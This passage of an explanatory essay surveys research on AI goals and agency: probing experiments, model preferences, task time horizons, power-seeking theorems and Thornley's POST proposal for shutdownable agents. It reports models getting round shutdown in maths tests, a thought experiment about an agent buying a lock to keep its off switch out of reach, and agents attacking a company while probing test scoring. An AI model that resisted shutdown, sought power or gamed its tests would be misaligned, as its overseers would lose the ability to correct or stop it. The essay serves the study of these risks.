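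To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained separate networks, called probes, to read its activity. The best kind of probe correctly identified the contents of a square about 70 per cent of the time, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded by the probe. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

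That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong map will sometimes justify a wrong move by chance. The model has only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (87 per cent) slightly better than the decoded map (82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because the map reduced a vague representation of position to a single square.

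A further probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted the next five moves exactly at most 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The probes show that the model contains information about the goal and the next few moves, but not that it uses this information. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they edited every layer at once.

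### Whether models have preferences of their own

Researchers choose the goal in a maze experiment, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also have consistent preferences of their own about the world. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked them to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to another.

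They then looked for utilities that would explain these choices. Since a model may choose differently when someone repeats a question, they allowed each outcome's utility to vary around an average:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84 per cent of the time.

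Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. As models grew, their choices fitted a utility function better, and the utilities they gave to gambles moved closer to the gambles' expected utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

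Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that real value systems have emerged in language models.

Forcing a choice between two options makes some kinds of incoherence hard to see. A graduate who can't rank a career in law against one in an orchestra will still pick one if she may answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a better test would be to add a small improvement to one option, such as an extra £500 from the orchestra, and see whether the choice changes. Swapping the order of the options can also hide incoherence, because a model that always picks whichever comes first will seem indifferent between them. Wang,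 Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large biases towards one position in several models and corrected for them.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, got much less orderly results when they looked at trade-offs. They gave eight models choices involving shutdown, deletion, loss of computing power and similar outcomes, and varied the severity of those outcomes. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario type, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence.

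These results can both be right, because *Utility Engineering* mostly tested how models rank outcomes, while *Beyond Mimicry* tested how much they would give up to avoid them. A model may consistently rank deletion below a minor restriction without being consistent about how much it would give up to avoid either.

Later work fits this explanation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices between investments were almost perfectly transitive. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable but their strength varied, which affected choices only when two options were nearly equal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about what a person would want in a flight, a flat or a hotel, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the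 answers. For example, a model would be inconsistent if it said that a traveller would pay £50 to avoid a second stop and £100 to avoid the first, but £250 to avoid both, even though its ranking of the flights would be sensible. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

### Preferences that do not motivate

A model's consistent ranking in a questionnaire need not affect what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

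They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome ranked high in the model's own preferences in one version of the task and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without knowing which version it came from.

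| What differed between the two versions | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for special effort or no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. Directly asking the models for effort improved their work, so they could do better, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve it. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the consequences.

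This is good evidence against treating every fitted utility function as a set of goals, but it doesn't show that the preferences have no influence. A conscientious translator may care which charities her clients support and still translate equally well for all of them. Her preference would show if she could choose her clients.

Wang and colleagues studied choices of that kind in 20 models. The strongest was GPT-5.4, which other models have since overtaken. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one it chose. The tasks included sorting words, inventing metaphors, answering questions from the public and doing samples of professional work. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

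The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also strongly preferred questions designed to produce the kind of text that models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure" (their quotation marks). A simpler description would be that models choose questions whose answers resemble what they tend to write anyway.

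Because the models have to do the tasks they choose, their choices are more than survey answers, but this may not give them a stake in the result. A person who chooses to sort 160 words loses part of her afternoon, but nobody knows whether a model loses anything that matters to it. The experiment shows stable tendencies in what models choose, which would be enough for an assistant to steer its users towards some tasks and away from others.

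### How long a task models can complete

A model that lost track of its goal every few minutes could not finish a day's work. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later corrections reduced METR's estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers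 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

These figures fit badly with the idea that more capable models become worse at pursuing long tasks, but they don't contradict the error-incoherence results. Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. We can compare how models with horizons of one hour and twelve hours would do on the same one-hour task, scored only as a pass or a fail:

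| Time horizon | Success rate | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 hours | 94% | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.94 |

The second model fails about a ninth as often and its results vary much less, yet its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the example shows that a model can stay on task for much longer while a larger share of its error comes from variance.

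The time horizon has the opposite limitation. It measures how often models succeed at tasks people set them, mostly in software, but not whether their failures have anything in common. A model that completes half of its long tasks might make a different mistake on each of the others, or the same mistake every time.

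## Whether the danger lies in optimisation or in agency

People choose the tasks in METR's tests, so a model could do well on them without doing anything it wasn't asked to do. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical model like this and argues that it could still be deadly.

The model predicts text. It produces better ideas than almost anyone, but it has no goals, keeps no memory between answers, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When she asks for a better way, it gives her a few lines of code that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each one, and run all of that code.

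The owner reads the program and decides not to run it, but the essay considers what might have happened if she had. The program might have crashed, or placed a great many orders. Or one copy of the model, asked for further suggestions, might have found that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to keep time and store results. Other copies could then have improved on that, until the best-organised part of the system shut down the rest and used every computer it could reach to get paperclips. This could have happened without anyone training the model to pursue this goal, because the model was good at answering questions and setting up an agent was a good answer to the question it was given.

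The argument has four premises:

1. Training a model to give good answers can make it able to find extremely effective plans, even if it has no goals.
2. Some of the most effective plans involve setting up an agent.
3. The model knows enough to write an agent that works, or one that can repair itself.
4. Somebody carries out the plan.

The third premise is the weakest because long programs tend to accumulate errors, as noted in the essay. The fourth is easier to accept now than it was in 2022. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes AI systems that already click, type and search on a user's computer, and expects developers to give later systems tools for running code as well.

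According to the essay, forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling a different model. If the owner asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model might help her invent a self-replicating machine that somebody could later misuse.

### Whether agency and optimisation power are independent

One commenter on the essay objects that agency and optimisation power are not independent on any reasonable definition of either. If "independent" means that each can exist without the other, the commenter is wrong, because the gadget on the lock optimises without being an agent, and the disconnected route planner may be an agent with no power over the deliveries.

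The reply is more convincing as a claim that optimisation power and agency usually go together. Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* compares a ball rolling down a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift the ball over it. Adding an agent lets the system reach its target despite many more kinds of disturbance.

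In the paperclip story, too, the model's list of ideas does nothing by itself, and the system becomes hard to stop only after parts of it start checking results and correcting mistakes. In the factory example, people take the actions. The essay therefore makes a good case that a model can be dangerous without being an agent, but in its examples an agent of some kind still has to carry out the plan.

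### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result about machines that act for themselves. The machine is in a world with a finite number of states, and its reward at each step depends on the state it is in. They ask which actions are best under most of the reward functions the machine might have.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or keep working. While it works, it can move every minute between sorting, packing and sweeping. There are 24 ways to assign the values 9, 6, 4 and 1 to being off and the three jobs. Being off is worth 9 in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot does best to stay on and do the job worth 9.

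The proof relies on swaps like these. In any order where being off is worth 9, swapping that value with the value of one of the jobs gives an order in which the robot should stay on. There are three jobs to swap with, so each order that favours switching off has three counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

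γ is the factor by which the machine discounts reward for each further step, V*(s) is the total discounted reward it can get by acting optimally from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it gets whatever it does next. E averages over the rewards the machine might have, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step. If all 24 orders are equally likely, being off has a power of 5, the average of the four values. Sorting has a power of 8.25, because the robot can go from there to the best of the three jobs.

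More generally, suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and the futures open after the first include a copy of those open after the second. Then the first action is optimal under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the second is.

The theorem assumes that the machine is a perfect as-if maximiser, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward function. It need not deliberate, since a table with the right move for every state would be enough. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this kind of argument to machines that don't act optimally, provided that changing their targets redirects their choices.

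### What the count of goals leaves out

A robot acts on the rewards it has, even if most shufflings of those rewards would favour staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) suggests that the result about shufflings is meant to show how easily a slightly different design or training process could have produced a robot that avoids shutdown. But training doesn't pick a shuffling at random, so that conclusion needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

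Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take training into account. They assume that a program learns some reward function that gives the right behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. They then consider a new situation from which the program can't get back to any familiar one. For any function that favours shutting down there, they swap the rewards for being off and for a state the program can keep revisiting. If the program gives enough weight to later rewards, it now gets more reward by staying on, and the new function fits the training equally well.

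Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. He seems to be right that the reward functions are not equally likely. But a program can still misapply what it has learned when its situation changes. In one experiment he describes, a program had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, though the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested also showed some attraction to useless keys.

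Thorstad also objects to how the argument counts states. Suppose that instead of switching off, the robot could enter a permanent dream in which it counted sheep in seven different ways and moved freely between them. If ten different values were assigned at random to the seven dreams and three jobs, the highest would go to a dream seven times in ten. By the original reasoning, most robots should choose to dream forever, and we could make them harmless by offering them the dream. If we reply that a sensible robot would see little difference between the ways of counting sheep, we can no longer infer much from the number of states.

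The theorem is valid, but applying it to a real machine requires knowing which differences matter to that machine. The score in bits has the same weakness.

### From some power to all of it

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal machines that give later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that intelligent agents will pursue it. He also gives examples in which power would not help. If an assistant's only goal is to bring a customer a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve itself or gather resources will only delay the milk. But such a goal may be hard to specify safely. If "soon" means in the fewest ticks of the customer's watch, the assistant could do well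 by breaking the watch.

In formal work, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may have some tendency to keep their options open. But as Thorstad explains, Gallow denies that this would give them a reason to disempower humanity. An agent might have fewer options if there were fewer people to deal with, and a tendency to keep options open is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible.

Thorstad adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a catastrophe, we need to think that an AI would care more about gaining power than about avoiding the harm of disempowering everyone. Coherent preferences don't imply this, since someone who ranked human welfare above everything else could also be coherent.

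He supports his optimism partly by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the request better than a crude maximiser would, but it is weak evidence about how a model would act. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, for example, did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly.

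### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that we can have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Companies would offer many bounded services instead. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another might look for faults in them, and a third might estimate the costs, while people chose the site and approved the plans. Drexler argues that we need not treat such a collection as one agent, because its members can compete or criticise one another's work.

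The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a reason for doubt, because they think groups such as companies and states can be agents, even though a state's politicians are often opponents. Suppose one service writes advertisements, another measures sales and a third moves the budget to whatever sells best. If a competitor cuts its prices, the three will adjust together, though none has the goal of selling more. Tests like the one Jørgensen and colleagues propose could help show whether the group is an agent, which would depend on how people had connected the services.

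A collection of AI services could have a strong effect on the world even if it was not an agent. *The ground of optimization* discusses Drexler's proposal and places optimising systems between AI services in general and goal-directed agents. A program that recognises faces is a service but not an optimising system, while a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. Drexler's proposal would reduce the danger of a system that schemes to protect its goals, but it would not by itself prevent a group of services from pushing sales, or anything else, too far.

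The paperclip essay raises a different problem, since its text predictor is already a bounded service. It becomes part of an agent when somebody connects its answers to a computer, which takes only a few lines of code. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, because customers would often prefer an assistant that orders the groceries to one that suggests a shopping list. So Drexler's proposal could be built, but it would probably need rules about how people may combine services.

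### Leaving gaps about when to stop

Thornley accepts that developers will build agents and looks for a way to keep them from resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, he points out that ensuring agents never have the means to resist would be difficult and would make them less useful, since we want them to use web browsers and robot limbs. He therefore tries to remove their motive to resist.

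Suppose an agent runs an online shop. If someone shuts it down tonight, it will have earned its user £100, and if it runs all week, it will earn £1,000. There is an even chance that someone will press the off switch tonight. The agent could spend £10 of the earnings on a lock for the cupboard that holds the switch, which would reduce that chance to one in ten. Its expected earnings are

- without the lock: (0.5 × £100) + (0.5 × £1,000) = £550
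- with the lock: (0.1 × £90) + (0.9 × £990) = £900

An agent that maximises expected earnings will buy the lock. Thornley proved a more general result that doesn't require maximisation. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that the agent has no aversion to interfering with the switch in itself. If such an agent prefers what it expects when the switch stays unpressed to what it expects when someone presses it, it will try to stop anyone from pressing it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the switch pressed.

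An agent that was exactly indifferent about when to stop would no longer be indifferent if either option improved by a pound, but a gap in its preferences, like the graduate's between law and the orchestra, could remain. Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent would prefer £1,000 to £990 if it ran all week either way, but it would have no preference between running all week and stopping tonight, however much it earned in each case.

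Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent won't pay to change when it stops. It compares its options as if it could not affect the timing. If the agent stops tonight, the lock reduces its earnings from £100 to £90, and if it runs all week, from £1,000 to £990. It therefore doesn't buy the lock. This would still work if the agent wanted paperclips instead of money for its user. (A fixed policy can protect it from money pumps, as it protected the owner of the egg.)

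*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses gaps, but for a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences. The paper treats each choice as an ordinary act paired with a decision about whether to shut down, and requires preferences about each part to be independent of preferences about the other.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley defines "preference" by behaviour, so that an agent prefers one thing if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. He and his colleagues can therefore try to train gaps in an agent's preferences directly. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) let programs collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. A program played the same grid 32 times with no record of its earlier runs, and received a smaller reward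 for each coin the more often it had already chosen a run of the same length. Its best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it could in that time.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices of this kind. The average probability Qwen gave the longer run fell from 99.5 per cent before training to 48.7 per cent afterwards. After training, both models almost always picked the best option for the length they chose.

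The researchers then gave the models a new kind of question, similar to the choice about the lock. In these questions, changing the chance of shutdown would raise the expected score but lower the score for every possible length.

| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions where influencing it was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
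| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

The training clearly carried over to new questions, but a 30 per cent chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high in a powerful agent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised the score for every length, so it had not learned exactly the intended rule. Both models chose between written options, which is much easier to get right than a year of work in the outside world.

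Thorstad objects that POST can make agents much less useful. If the shop's agent treats a flat battery as a shutdown, it will refuse to spend £10 on a spare for the same reason it refuses to buy the lock, and its user will lose £350 on average. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he would be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores the effect of his choice on whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues know about this drawback. Their measure of usefulness counts only how well an agent does given the run length it chose, because rewarding total coins would teach it to prefer longer runs.

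Thorstad also doubts that agents need such drastic treatment. His dog wants to eat something revolting it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent that preferred to keep running might change its mind when someone asked it to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. This works if the agent cares about the harm, but Thornley designed POST for agents that may not.

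The evidence on current models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced that rate to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The models may only have been trying to finish the problems, which would require them to pursue a goal to some degree but not to have a stable preference for staying on.

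A commenter asked whether a POST agent might build other agents that did resist shutdown. The reply was that POST alone doesn't rule this out, but exact copies would also be neutral, and making capable agents that weren't neutral would probably require a separate training project. The original agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide that project in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing it.

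### How the failures would differ

A strong optimiser that is not an agent can do harm without planning to. Suppose a news site uses a program that tries out thousands of headlines and keeps the ones that get the most clicks. After a year, the headlines may be making readers anxious, though nobody set out to frighten them. The program won't hide this or stop the editor from switching it off, but she may not notice the problem while the clicks keep rising. She could limit the damage by having the program search less hard, as a quantiliser does.

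If she instead hires an agent to increase clicks and bans frightening headlines, it may switch to frightening photographs. Grietzer's practices are meant to exclude such workarounds, because the agent is judged on its actions as well as its results. An agent can also cause serious harm while pursuing a narrow aim. According to METR's August 2026 account, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a test was scoring them.

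An incoherent agent may fail in a different way each time. An agent running a dam, for example, might put flood safety first on some days and electricity first on others. Engineers would learn little about the next failure from fixing the last one, and if errors vary more on longer tasks, as Hägele and colleagues found, testing the agent on short tasks could be misleading. Such an agent would probably be bad at a long campaign against its operators, because it would keep undoing its own work, but it could still flood a town by opening the gates at the wrong moment.

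The table shows which properties each argument needs:

| Argument | Strong optimisation | Agency | Coherent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text predictor suggests a plan that gets out of control | Yes, in finding the plan | Only in whoever or whatever carries it out | No |
| Pushing hard on a proxy damages what people really want | Yes | No | No, a score to push on is enough |
| Most reward functions favour keeping options open | Yes, perfect optimisation in the original theorem | No, a fixed table of moves is enough | Yes, choices must fit a reward function |
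| An agent stops people from switching it off | Enough to interfere with the switch | Yes | Partly, it must prefer to keep running |
| An agent disempowers humanity to achieve its goals | Yes, enough to overcome resistance | Yes | Largely, with goals that outweigh human welfare |
| An erratic agent causes a disaster by accident | Only enough to get control of something dangerous | Yes | No |
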